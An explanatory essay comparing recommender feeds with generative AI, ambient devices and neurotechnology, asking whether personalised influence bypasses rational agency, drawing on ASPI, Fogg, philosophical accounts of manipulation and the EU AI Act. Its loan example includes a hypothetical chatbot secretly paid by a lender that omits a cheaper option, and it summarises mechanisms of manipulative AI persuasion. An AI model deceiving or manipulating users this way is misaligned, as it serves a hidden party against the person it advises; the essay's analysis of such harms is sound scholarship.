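# Can AI Personalisation Bypass Rational Agency? Generative AI, Ambient Computing and Neurotechnology Compared with Recommender Systems

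## The claim that new technologies can steer people without their reasoning

Personalisation means adapting content, style or timing to data about a particular person. A running app personalises when it sends a reminder at the hour its owner usually goes out. Advertisers, social media companies and political campaigns have used personalisation for years. Researchers and policy analysts now disagree about whether newer technologies make it more worrying by allowing it to bypass a person's rational agency. Rational agency is the capacity to form beliefs and choose actions by weighing reasons that one can recognise as reasons. An influence bypasses this capacity when it changes a belief or an action without engaging that weighing.

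The best-known recent statement of this worry in policy writing comes from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that advises the Australian government on defence and security. In *Persuasive Technologies in China*, Zhang, Ryan and colleagues (2024) write that generative AI, ambient technologies and neurotechnology act on mind and body much faster than earlier tools and in "far more intimate and subconscious ways". They conclude that these technologies let malign actors sway opinions and actions "without the conscious autonomy of users".

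### The technologies

The older technology in the comparison is the recommender system, software that selects and ranks existing items for a user by predicting how that user will respond. A familiar example is the feed of short videos on a phone. The European Union's Digital Services Act defines the term more broadly, as any fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest information or to decide how prominently it appears, including in search results. The definition does not require the platform to know anything about the user, so a "most read today" list that is the same for every visitor would seem to qualify.

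Generative AI, such as a chatbot that drafts a cover letter, produces new material instead of selecting from existing material. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *generative artificial intelligence* in its glossary as models that imitate the structure of their input data to produce synthetic text, images, audio or video. This matters for persuasion because a feed can only offer the most suitable video that somebody has already made, while a chatbot can write a new argument in response to a particular person's doubt.

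Ambient computing puts sensors and AI into worn devices, homes and vehicles, which then act without being asked each time. ZDNET, a technology site, gives the example of home heating that adjusts itself from the patterns it has learned. *Ubiquitous computing*, a topic page from the engineering association IEEE, describes a device that holds back notifications when it detects that its owner is in a meeting. A persuader could use the same control over timing. The inputs can include voice, gesture, gaze and physiological signals. According to IEEE's *Ambient Intelligence*, how to give people a real way to override or switch off such sensing is still a research problem.

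UNESCO defines neurotechnology as any device, system or procedure that interacts with the human nervous system. The United Nations agency's member states adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. UNESCO's two examples are a consumer headband that picks up the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG) to help with sleep or concentration, and deep brain stimulation, which uses an implant to act directly on the brain and relieve symptoms of Parkinson's disease. UNESCO separates neural data from heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements, which can also be used to guess a person's mental state but can be collected without neurotechnology.

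None of the four technologies has to personalise. A chatbot can give every user the same argument, and an ambient system can switch on the same light for anyone who enters a room.

### ASPI's argument and its evidence

Zhang and colleagues contrast the newer tools with recommendation feeds. They argue that current consumer products influence people through recommendations, and that the algorithms learn from choices people make consciously, "at least initially". The problem arises later, when the feed mostly reflects a person's existing opinions and offers less to choose from. The newer tools collect more data, analyse it more deeply and connect more directly to physiological and emotional reactions. Zhang and colleagues see a risk that this will take human choice out of the process entirely.

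The ASPI argument fits neurotechnology and wristbands that read a pulse, but it fits generative AI rather badly. An ordinary chatbot receives typed sentences, which people compose on purpose and with more deliberation than they give to a swipe on a feed. If chatbots do bypass people's reasoning, they must do it by some means other than a connection to the body, and the ASPI argument does not identify one.

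The line between old and new technologies also moves. *It's not too late to regulate persuasive technologies* (2024), published on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, within days of the report, applies the label "persuasive technologies" to TikTok's predictive algorithm and addictive design features. TikTok is a feed, and if feeds belong to the same family as brain–computer interfaces, the difference between them is one of degree and has to be measured.

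Zhang and colleagues' report instead draws its evidence from Chinese companies whose products already serve propaganda, military or public-security agencies. Midu, for instance, supplies generative AI tools that government and Communist Party bureaus use to strengthen their control of public opinion. Other cases concern makers of wearable and brain-sensing devices. The uses include open propaganda, disinformation aimed at foreign audiences, and joint military–civilian projects. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in The Strategist that most of the cases are domestic, and offer them as glimpses of what China might later do abroad.

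All of this evidence documents companies, customers and uses, but it does not measure whether anyone changed their mind. A bureau's decision to buy a tool is decent evidence that officials expect it to work, but weak evidence that it does. A tool may also work without persuading anyone. For example, a bureau can tighten its control of public opinion by finding and removing posts, which requires neither tailored messages nor access to people's emotions.

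The US State Department's Global Engagement Center, which Congress had charged with countering foreign propaganda and disinformation, funded the report. The Congressional Research Service's *Termination of the State Department’s Global Engagement Center* (2024) records that the center's legal authority lapsed on 23 December 2024, about four weeks after the report appeared. ASPI states that it keeps its editorial independence. The funding may help to explain why the report looks at Chinese firms, but it has little bearing on the general claim, which would apply equally to a headband from California or Tianjin. NDTV's *Made In China AI Is Getting More Persuasive* (2024), a syndicated column on the report, makes a similar point when it says that Chinese companies are following methods developed by large American technology firms.

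Daria Impiombato, who co-wrote the report, made its case on the Australian news podcast 7am in July 2025. According to the producers' summary of the episode, *How China uses persuasive technology for social control* (2025), neurotechnologies collect data from the brain and persuasive technologies use the data to influence how a person feels. This distinction is helpful because a claim about steering people needs evidence that the second step works. A device might read a mood accurately and still have no effective way to change it.

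### What "persuasive technology" meant before

Zhang and colleagues credit the term "persuasive technology" to B. J. Fogg, a Stanford researcher whose 2003 book *Persuasive Technology* defines it as "any interactive computing system designed to change people's attitudes or behaviors". Fogg traced its earliest signs to the late 1970s and the Body Awareness Resource Network, a program that taught adolescents about smoking, drugs and exercise. The research field dates from a 1997 conference on human–computer interaction, and *Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) gave it definitions and examples, most of them benign. They include a heart-rate monitor that sounds an alarm when a runner's pulse leaves a chosen zone and a CD-ROM character that praises children for eating vegetables.

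Fogg defined persuasion more narrowly than everyday usage does. The definition in *Persuasive Technology* excludes coercion and deception, and implies that the person changes voluntarily. When students offered banner ads with fake warnings about the user's computer as examples of persuasion on the web, Fogg rejected them because such ads, though they may change what people do, work by deceiving them. Zhang and colleagues kept the term but defined a persuasive technology as one that works "by exploiting physiological and cognitive reactions or vulnerabilities". A calorie counter that someone buys to change their own diet clearly fits Fogg's definition, but it is doubtful that it fits Zhang and colleagues' definition.

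If the definition of a persuasive technology includes exploiting people's reactions or vulnerabilities, then persuasive technologies do this by definition, and no experiment is needed to show it. But the definition can't settle whether a given chatbot, earbud or headband is persuasive in this sense, so that question remains open.

Fogg and ASPI also differ on intention. For Fogg, a rainstorm that makes people buy umbrellas does not persuade them, because nobody meant it to. He holds that machines have no intentions of their own either, so a computer counts as persuasive only when it inherits an intention from the people who design it, give it to somebody else or adopt it for themselves. Under this definition, a feed that shifts its users' politics as a side effect of keeping them watching would not count as persuading them politically. ASPI's wording is inconsistent, since its key findings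 refer to any digital system that "shapes" attitudes and behaviour, while its introduction refers to systems "designed to" shape them. The broader wording may be more useful to someone whose opinions have shifted, because unintended influence can also bypass reasoning.

### Three claims inside one

The sentence about "conscious autonomy" combines three claims that researchers can test separately:

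1. Personal data makes influence stronger. A message, a suggestion or a moment fitted to one person moves that person more than the same thing unfitted.
2. The influence works around the person's reasoning, instead of offering reasons or evidence that the person can inspect and reject.
3. The newer technologies do this more than feeds do.

Any of these can hold without the others. A doctor who explains a risk using a patient's own test results is personalising, and is probably more convincing for it, but the patient has received better reasons and nothing has gone around them. In the other direction, one of Fogg's ethically doubtful examples from 1998 is a computerised slot machine that uses animation and narration to make gambling more compelling. It needs no data about the gambler. And if personalised influence does slip past reasoning, feeds may manage it just as well as chatbots or headbands.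 UNESCO's Recommendation, at any rate, does not draw ASPI's line. A single paragraph asks governments to address recommender systems, nudging, marketing during sleep and "closed-loop environments" together. (A closed loop is a system that measures a person's response, adjusts what it does and measures again.)

People most often conflate the first two claims. The NDTV column cites a study in the journal *Science* in which conversations with AI models weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, including beliefs they called important to their identity. This is strong influence through personalised dialogue, but it does not establish that the dialogue bypassed anyone's reasoning. The models could plausibly have given people evidence, which they then weighed. The second claim is also the hardest to settle, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative.

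### How an experiment measures persuasion

The standard tool for the first claim is the randomised experiment. Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 adults and let a computer assign each of them by chance to one of two groups. One group spends ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for a higher fuel tax. The other, the control group, chats about gardening. Afterwards everyone rates their support for the tax from 0 to 100. Chance assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so a gap between them that is too large to be luck must come from the conversation. The persuasive effect is the gap between the averages:

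$$\text{effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{exposed}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

If the control group averages 50 and the other group 54, the estimated effect is 4 points. Chance also affects the result, and the researchers can estimate by how much. If individual answers typically lie about 25 points from the average, groups of 1,000 give a margin of error of roughly 2.2 points either way, so the true effect is probably between 1.8 and 6.2 points. With only 100 people in each group, the margin would be about 7 points, and the researchers could not rule out chance as the explanation for a 4-point difference.

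Researchers usually report such effects in percentage points, which can mean two different things. When the outcome is a yes or a no, a rise in support from 40% to 44% is four percentage points, meaning that about four more people in every hundred said yes. On a 0-to-100 scale, four points is a shift in the average. Everyone may have moved a little, or one person in ten may have moved by 40 points while the rest didn't move at all. Neither figure shows how long the change lasts unless the researchers ask again some weeks later.

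To test whether personal data helps, a study needs a third group that uses the same chatbot after it has been given facts about each participant. If this group averages 55, the personalised chatbot has an effect of 5 points, but only 1 of those points comes from the personal data, because the generic version already produced 4. A headline saying that a "personalised AI" shifted opinion by 5 points would be accurate but would mislead most readers. A 1-point difference is also well inside the margin of error above, so a study has to be very large to tell a small benefit from none.

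None of these numbers shows how the influence worked. An effect of 5 points could arise because people found the argument good or because they wore down. To test the second claim, researchers have to vary something else, such as the quality of the reasons (with length and tone held fixed) or whether participants know what the system is trying to do. If weak reasons move people as far as strong ones, that suggests the reasons were not what persuaded them. It doesn't prove this, because people can weigh reasons sincerely but badly.

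Fogg's 1998 paper advises researchers to measure behaviour rather than attitudes. Behaviour is harder to change, matters more outside the laboratory, and can be recorded without relying on self-reports. It is often the only sensible outcome to record for a thermostat or a headband, which may never present an argument to anyone.

The other concerns comparisons between media, which Fogg called a dead end, and it is discouraging for the third claim. An experimenter can show that one program persuades better than one video or one pamphlet, but the result can't be generalised to all programs, videos and pamphlets because the items tested differ in too many ways at once. A trial of "chatbots" against "feeds" would have the same problem. Fogg proposed comparing one aspect of computing technology with another instead. Here, that means testing personalised messages against generic ones, or a well-timed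 prompt against a randomly timed one, and then asking which of the newer devices have the features that made a difference.

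## What it means to bypass rational agency

A trial can show that a well-timed prompt influences people more than a randomly timed one. To conclude that the prompt bypassed their reasoning, researchers first need to decide what counts as bypassing it. Philosophers have proposed several tests, mostly as accounts of manipulation, and these often lead to different conclusions about the same feed or chatbot.

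### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) use the example of a car dealership manager who wants the sales team to work longer hours. The manager can argue that summer shoppers stay out later, so late shifts would bring in more commission. This is rational persuasion, because the staff can examine the argument and reject it. Susser et al. also count an open offer of overtime pay as persuasion. If neither works, the manager can threaten to fire anyone who goes home early, which is coercion because it leaves the staff only one acceptable option.

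Coercion depends on reasoning rather than bypassing it. A threat only works on someone who understands it and can see that giving in is the least bad choice. Susser and colleagues mention Germans who refused, under threat of death, to give up their Jewish neighbours to the Nazis. The threat took away their good options, but they still decided for themselves.

Most philosophers place manipulation between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, describes a man called Irving who wants a woman called Tonya to change her plans and has run out of good arguments. He might exaggerate the advantages of his own plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, sulk, or make her doubt her judgement until she relies on his. These tactics leave her with a choice but give her no good reason to change her plans. Plenty of harmless behaviour also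 fits that description. A candidate who dresses up for a job interview gives the employer very little evidence about what they are like day to day, but hardly anyone would call this manipulative. An account of manipulation must therefore explain how Irving differs from the candidate.

One proposal explains manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote an early study of informed consent, describe a patient who takes a drug because the doctor would be upset by a refusal. The patient is unconvinced and could refuse, but refusing would be awkward. The proposal explains nagging and sulking well but lying badly, and most of its defenders present pressure as one form of manipulation among several. Pressure also leaves the person's reasoning intact, since the patient has correctly concluded that refusing would be awkward.

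### Bypassing and subverting reason

In the literal sense, an influence bypasses reason if deliberation plays no part in the behaviour it produces. The best example is an imaginary message, too brief to notice, that makes people in a cinema buy a Coke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example but warns that popular accounts wildly exaggerate what subliminal advertising can do. Hypnosis and behavioural conditioning, as films portray them, would also qualify. But everyday manipulation almost never works this way. When Irving makes Tonya feel guilty, she still thinks about what to do, so none of his tactics would count as bypassing reason.

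A looser version counts any non-rational influence on a decision. Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This version covers the guilt trip, but it may also cover things few people would want to call manipulation, such as a gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet or a parent asking a child, "How would you feel if somebody did that to you?"

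Some recent accounts still treat manipulation as hostile to reason but don't require it to bypass rational capacities. Moti Gorin describes it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and adds that the target's rational capacities may be working normally. Massimo Renzo goes further and argues that manipulators depend on those capacities. In Shakespeare's Othello, Iago leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspect his wife, and the scheme works only because Othello reasons from what looks like evidence. These accounts still have to specify which reasons matter, because what would actually be good for someone, what would make sense given their beliefs and what morality requires can all differ.

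This bears on ASPI's claim about influence without users' "conscious autonomy", by which Zhang and colleagues seem to mean something close to literal bypassing. Evidence that people think hard while they talk to a chatbot would count against that claim. But if Gorin and Renzo are right, it would not show that the chatbot wasn't manipulating them, because people can think hard about misleading reasons.

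### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. They defend this definition with two stories about someone who loves martinis but should not drink. In the first, friends put the finest martinis in front of the drinker, who gives in. In the second, friends secretly agree to share articles about the calories in alcohol where the drinker will see them, and the drinker decides to stay sober. Susser and colleagues hold that only the second group of friends is manipulative, even though it brings about the better decision. In the first story, the drinker could see what was going on and resist it.

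An influence can count as open even if people don't understand the psychology behind it. A smoker who sees a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet can guess that health officials are trying to disgust people into quitting. If the alcohol industry had paid the officials to move smokers on to drink, the same picture would be a hidden influence, because the smoker's reasonable guess about their motive would be wrong.

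The account can be applied fairly precisely to real products. Uber's maps of rider demand mixed current demand with predictions, which misled drivers about where they would earn more, so Susser and colleagues count the maps as manipulative. Uber also lined up a driver's next ride before the current one had ended. Drivers may have felt pressured, but they could see what was happening, so this practice is not clearly manipulative. Their clearest case comes from a leaked Facebook document, reported in 2017, on how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt insecure. Facebook denied that it offered such targeting.

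The obvious objection is that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure happen openly. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, concludes that manipulation is sometimes overt. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who sees through a guilt trip and gives in anyway either could not resist, which makes it coercion, or acted on a bad reason. The reply is consistent, but it means that ordinary speakers are wrong about some of the cases they most confidently call manipulation.

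The calorie articles create a more serious problem for using this account as a test of bypassing. The drinker read true information, weighed it and made a sensible decision, so it is hard to find a step that bypassed reasoning. Susser and colleagues accept this, writing that their concern is with awareness rather than rationality and that a manipulated person can still decide rationally. An influence can therefore be hidden without bypassing reasoning. It may also keep working after somebody points it out, since knowing about a bias does not necessarily remove its effect.

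### Trickery and exploited weaknesses

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) argues that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this view, which treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, the most influential one.

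Iago is again the model case, since he gives Othello a false belief and the unwarranted jealousy that follows from it. Trickery does not require lies. A lender can trick borrowers with accurate figures by printing a low monthly payment in huge type and the total cost in tiny type. The account has more difficulty with nagging, which need not cause any false belief or unsuitable emotion. Noggle has since proposed that pressure works by getting people to make another kind of mistake, acting against their own better judgement. It is not clear that nagging works this way, since someone may give in because peace and quiet really is worth more to them than winning.

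Defenders of the trickery view also disagree about whose standards apply. In the 1996 version, the manipulator must regard the belief or emotion as faulty. Others, such as Anne Barnhill, apply an objective standard. The objective version is much easier to apply to software, because an observer can check whether a user came away with a false belief without establishing whether the language model regards that belief as faulty.

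A related approach focuses on the weakness that the manipulator uses. Joel Rudinow defined manipulation in 1978 as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Susser and colleagues included a similar idea in their definition of online manipulation in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, although *Online Manipulation* treats hiddenness as the only strict requirement and weaknesses as the usual means. This account connects personal data to manipulation more directly than the others, because a system with access to someone's history can search for weaknesses peculiar to that person. A billboard can only play on weaknesses that most people share, such as giving too much weight to the first price they see.

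Using knowledge of a weakness is not always exploitation. An app that reminds a forgetful patient to take a pill uses knowledge of that weakness to correct it. Susser and colleagues defend many "nudges" on these grounds. (A nudge changes how options are presented to steer people predictably, without removing any option or changing its cost much.) The idea of weakness also needs limits. *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, counts people as vulnerable if they differ from others on a measured psychological trait in a way that somebody can exploit. By that standard nearly everyone is vulnerable to something, which may well be true but makes the category less useful for identifying people who need special protection.

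Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, applied both ideas to generative AI in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). They call a system rationally persuasive when it relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulative when it exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. They list mechanisms that can contribute to harmful persuasion, including building trust and rapport, seeming human, personalisation, deception, and altering the environment in which people choose. Most of these also have honest uses, as when a good tutor builds rapport and personalises lessons. El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish harm from the outcome of persuasion from harm from the process, so a person whom a chatbot manipulates into choosing a good pension plan may still have been harmed.

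### Indifference to reasons

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, looks instead at how the influencer chose the method. On this view, manipulators want a certain effect and do not choose their method for its ability to reveal reasons to the other person. Klenk first called this carelessness, but *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that he dropped the word because it suggested laziness, when many manipulators plan with great care. One of his examples is a person who shares fake news to show which group they belong to. The sharer need not want anybody to believe a falsehood, so this may not be deception, but they chose the story for what it signals about them and not for any reason it gives the reader.

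This account suits software that learns by trial and error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content, notifications and layouts and keeps whatever increases some behaviour, such as buying. It could easily settle on tactics that people would call manipulative if a designer had chosen them deliberately. Susser and colleagues require someone to intend the influence to be hidden, so their definition would exclude a tactic that nobody noticed. Other philosophers call such influence "manipulation-like", or blame designers who took too little care to prevent it. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* focuses on influence that is not accidental, which is a weaker requirement than intention. A feed that had learned to sell umbrellas could then be a manipulator, though Fogg's rainstorm would still not count as persuading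 anyone to buy one.

A truthful salesperson is a harder case for the indifference account. Suppose the salesperson gives accurate facts about a washing machine only because they help close sales. The buyer gets good reasons and weighs them properly, yet the account seems to count this as manipulation. A defender could answer that the buyer was lucky, because nothing will keep the salesperson honest once accurate facts no longer help sales. Claudia Mills made a similar point when she wrote that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", for which a bad reason may serve as well as a good one. The defender's answer is a fair warning about the salesperson, but it doesn't show that anything went wrong in the buyer's reasoning, which a claim of bypassing has to show.

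### Emotions and habits that respond to reasons

Much good judgement doesn't involve slow, conscious deliberation. An experienced nurse may feel uneasy about a patient before being able to say why, and the unease may be a response to real signs. A driver brakes out of habit when a ball rolls into the road. If emotions and habits can respond to reasons in this way, an influence that works through them need not bypass rational agency. For example, a charity's photograph of a flooded village makes people feel pity, which is a sensible response to a flood. Susser and colleagues themselves say that autonomous people decide on the basis of emotions, convictions and commitments as well as beliefs.

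The objection refutes the view that an influence bypasses rational agency just because it is emotional or automatic. The usual reply is that accepting some emotional appeals as rational still leaves open the original question of which ones are manipulative.

A partial test is whether the feeling or habit would change if the relevant facts changed. Pity for the flooded village passes, because it would fade in most people who learned that the photograph was ten years old and that everyone had since moved back. If a device lifted someone's low mood by stimulating the brain, the improvement would fail the test, because it would last whatever happened to the village. The driver's habit passes, because the driver doesn't brake on an empty road. A habit of checking the phone at every buzz fails, because it continues whether or not the messages are ever worth reading.

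### What a person loses

Accounts of manipulation describe an influence, while accounts of autonomy describe the person influenced. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, contrary to what people often assume, and that researchers need empirical tests to show that a technology reduces autonomy. Sarah Buss had already argued that manipulation usually leaves the target to make a choice. Against Buss, one can say that false information makes it harder for people to reach their own goals, even if it doesn't change those goals. Whether this reduces their autonomy depends on what autonomy is.

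For Harry Frankfurt, people own an action when they endorse the desire that moves them to it. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, in *The Intercepted Self*, explain this with his example of two addicts who take a drug out of the same compulsion. One approves of being moved by the craving, and the other wishes it would go away. On this view, only the willing addict owns the action, and people lose autonomy when they act on desires they would disown.

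An influence that creates both a desire and the person's approval of it would pass Frankfurt's test, and approval may be easy to create. Cavalli, in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, recalls experiments at Lund University in which most people who were handed a photograph they had not chosen failed to notice and went on to explain why they had chosen it. Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar view of autonomy, added the condition that nobody has manipulated the reflection itself. This condition rules out such an influence, but it means that nobody can apply the endorsement account without first having an account of manipulation.

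A second tradition focuses on whether people respond to reasons. Its best-known version comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 book on moral responsibility, *Responsibility and Control*. Roughly, they ask whether the process behind a decision would have led to a different decision if there had been good reason for one. Someone who accepts a loan at 9% interest but would have refused it at 40% is responsive to reasons, while someone so frightened or exhausted that they would sign at any rate is not. This account is the easiest to test, because researchers can vary the reasons and see whether decisions change. Its weakness is that a person can respond well to every reason they know about even when someone else is hiding the most important one from them.

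Relational accounts start from the fact that nobody forms preferences alone. Cavalli treats autonomy as a matter of degree that varies with a person's circumstances, and quotes the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who called total freedom from outside influence "a philosophical fantasy". Schiller and colleagues (2025) describe the self as continually developing through its relations with other people, language and tools. On this view, an influence does not reduce autonomy merely because it comes from outside, since everything that makes up a person came partly from outside.

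What worries them is interception, by which they mean that an AI system anticipates a step before the person takes it. They look for it in three parts of life:

- **What people produce.** Someone who prompts a system for a finished text skips many choices, some deliberate and some automatic, that would have made the text their own.
- **The context they act in.** An assistant that says when to leave for the next meeting saves the user from checking the calendar, an email and a map. The user may also lose some practical grasp of how these fit together.
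- **Their relation to their own desires.** A companion chatbot that a company has optimised for engagement could learn to call up desires that the user would not otherwise have developed.

Schiller and colleagues see two ways this could go wrong over time. A system might hold people to their existing preferences, because predictable people are easier to serve, and so make it harder for them to notice that they want something else. Or it might follow every change in their preferences to keep them engaged. They also suggest that an assistant that removes too much uncertainty takes away some of people's sense that life could go differently.

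This is a philosophical argument about systems that only partly exist, and it contains no measurements. It also makes losses hard to identify. Schiller and colleagues retell Plato's story of King Thamus, who feared that people would depend on writing and that it would aid reminding rather than memory. He was arguably right about the dependence, but almost nobody now considers literacy an injury. A relational account needs a way to tell damage from the ordinary changes a new tool brings, and Schiller and colleagues mostly leave that question open.

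### One loan and five influences

An example makes the accounts easier to compare. Dana needs 3,000 euros to repair her car and is considering a quick, high-interest loan. A credit union would charge her less but take a week to lend her the money. In every version of the story, she takes the quick loan.

- **The ranked feed** shows her labelled loan adverts and cheerful videos about borrowing, because she lingers on them. Nobody at the company set out to make her borrow.
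- **The chatbot with true facts** has the job of setting out whatever bears on her decision. It tells her the total cost and mentions the credit union. Dana can't get to work without the car, so she decides that speed is worth the price.
- **The chatbot with a hidden sponsor** also says only true things, but the lender secretly pays for it and it never mentions the credit union.
- **The earpiece** detects that Dana is tired and suggests settling the matter tonight. She doesn't know that her tiredness is the trigger, but the company that designed it does.
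- **The mood device** is a headband that she wears for low spirits. Its maker has arranged for it to lift her mood while the loan offer is on the screen, and hasn't told her.

The earpiece and the headband work perfectly in this story, though real devices may not. The upper part of the table shows whether Dana was manipulated according to each account (or, in the first row, whether her reasoning was bypassed). The lower part shows whether she lost autonomy.

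| Account | Ranked feed | Chatbot with true facts | Chatbot with hidden sponsor | Earpiece | Mood device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal bypassing | No | No | No | No | Partly: the mood comes without reasons, but Dana still decides |
| Subverting reason | No: nobody intends it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden influence | No: nobody means to hide it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trickery | No: nobody tries to mislead her | No | Yes: she thinks the advice is neutral | Only if the aim is to make the loan seem more urgent than it is | Yes: the mood doesn't suit the offer |
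| Exploited weakness | Only if somebody aims it at her money worries | No | Yes, through deception | Yes: her tiredness | Yes, though the device creates the weakness |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Autonomy as endorsement** | Lost only if she disowns the wish to borrow | Kept | Kept for Frankfurt if she approves of the wish; lost for Dworkin | Lost if she disowns the wish in the morning | Kept for Frankfurt if the mood brings approval with it; lost for Dworkin |
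| **Autonomy as responsiveness to reasons** | Kept if she would refuse a worse loan | Kept | Ability intact, but one reason is missing | Lost if she would sign at any rate | Lost if she would sign at any rate |
| **Relational autonomy** | Gradual loss if the feed shapes what she wants | Possible loss if she stops working such things out | Loss: she relies on an adviser that serves someone else | Loss: the prompt comes before she raises the question | Loss: her mood no longer answers to her life |

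The sponsored chatbot counts as manipulative on every test, but it does not literally bypass Dana's reasoning, because she reads true sentences and thinks about them. Her conversation might differ from the honest one only by one missing line about the credit union, so an auditor who checked it for false statements would find none. If chatbots are dangerous mainly in this way, "bypassing" is a poor name for the danger.

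The feed has the opposite profile. It clearly fails only the indifference test, and it does so because of a feature that many feeds share. The choice of account can therefore determine in advance whether newer technologies are judged worse than feeds. A fair comparison has to apply the same account to every technology, because a writer who judges chatbots by the indifference test and feeds by the hidden-influence test will almost automatically find chatbots worse.

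Relational autonomy is also the only standard by which the honest chatbot might harm Dana. The harm, if it exists, would appear over years of asking the chatbot instead of working things out herself, and would not be visible in any single conversation.

### Where EU law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act turned ideas like these into rules. Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans a list of practices, and two of the bans concern influence. Violations carry fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

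Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also requires distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm, but it can cover influence that is completely open and truthful.

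The two bans reflect several accounts. The subliminal clause is close to literal bypassing, and "deceptive" matches trickery. "Purposefully manipulative" would be circular on its own, but the Act's introductory recitals describe techniques that people are unaware of, or are aware of but cannot control or resist. That description covers hidden influence and could also cover some open pressure, which Susser and colleagues would exclude. Article 5(1)(b) follows the exploited-weakness account. The reference to an impaired ability to decide is about the closest the law comes to responsiveness to reasons. No clause is specifically about endorsement or relational autonomy.

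Under Article 5, a company need not have aimed to distort behaviour, because having that effect is enough. This brings the law slightly closer to Klenk's view, although a company does not violate Article 5 merely by ignoring whether a ranking gives people reasons. Article 5 also requires that a person's decision change. This conflicts with the view of Susser and colleagues, who hold that people can be manipulated into doing what they would have done anyway, because the wrong lies in interfering with how they decide.

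The draft bans were narrower. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* criticised them for covering only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people made vulnerable by age or disability. The essay pointed out that the evidence for subliminal influence is weak, so the ban risked missing the methods that matter. The final text also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques and the exploitation of social and economic vulnerability. It did not adopt the essay's proposals to treat measured differences in personality as vulnerabilities, or to count lost time and lost autonomy as harms in themselves.

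The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 are not binding, but they indicate how it interprets the AI Act. They exempt lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason if it is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge freely. Under the guidelines, a system that learned manipulative techniques in training may count as purposefully manipulative even if no person intended them. One of their examples of economic exploitation is an algorithm that targets people in poor areas who are in serious financial trouble with adverts for predatory financial products.

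That example could bring Dana's feed within the law, even though on most of the accounts it does not bypass her rational agency. If the feed targets people in her financial position with loans that ruin them, Article 5(1)(b) could apply even if it uses no hidden technique. The earpiece is a less certain case because tiredness is not age, disability or a social or economic situation, so a regulator would probably have to show under Article 5(1)(a) that the secret timing was a manipulative technique. The mood device looks like the clearest violation, and the recitals mention that machine–brain interfaces could make such techniques easier.

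In all of these cases, the ban still requires significant harm. If the hidden sponsor costs Dana 150 euros in extra interest, the ban probably doesn't apply, although what the lender did is wrong on nearly every account of manipulation. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we turn to AI systems* (2026) proposes a standard that does not require significant harm. Influence would have to work through processes that a person can in principle notice, evaluate against their own goals and contest, and it could not exploit the system's superior knowledge of their weaknesses. The sponsored chatbot would fail this standard however small the loan. The proposal rests on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which does not directly bind private companies, so Dana could not rely on it against the lender unless legislators wrote the standard into ordinary law.

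## How recommender systems and social media feeds influence people

The feed in the loan example led Dana towards borrowing, although nobody at the company had planned it. This can happen because a feed ranks posts by how people will probably respond to them, and people respond to many things they would rather not have seen.

### How a feed ranks posts

When Dana opens the app, software first gathers candidates. These might be a thousand or so posts from accounts she follows, from accounts that similar users like and from whatever is popular that day. For each candidate, a model predicts how likely she is to respond in various ways, such as clicking, watching for more than 30 seconds, replying or sharing. The software then multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen and adds up the results:

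$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_k w_k \, P_k(x)$$

Here $P_k(x)$ is the probability that Dana gives response $k$ to post $x$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that response. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of her screen. The app logs what she does with them, and engineers use the logs to retrain the model.

Suppose a recommender system ranks two videos to determine which appears first. In one, a friend compares cheap loans. In the other, a stranger says that people who can't pay for car repairs deserve to walk. The weights and probabilities below are invented.

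| Response | Weight | Friend's video | Stranger's video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches for 30 seconds | 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Likes | 2 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Replies | 20 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Shares | 5 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| **Score** | | **1.10** | **1.92** |

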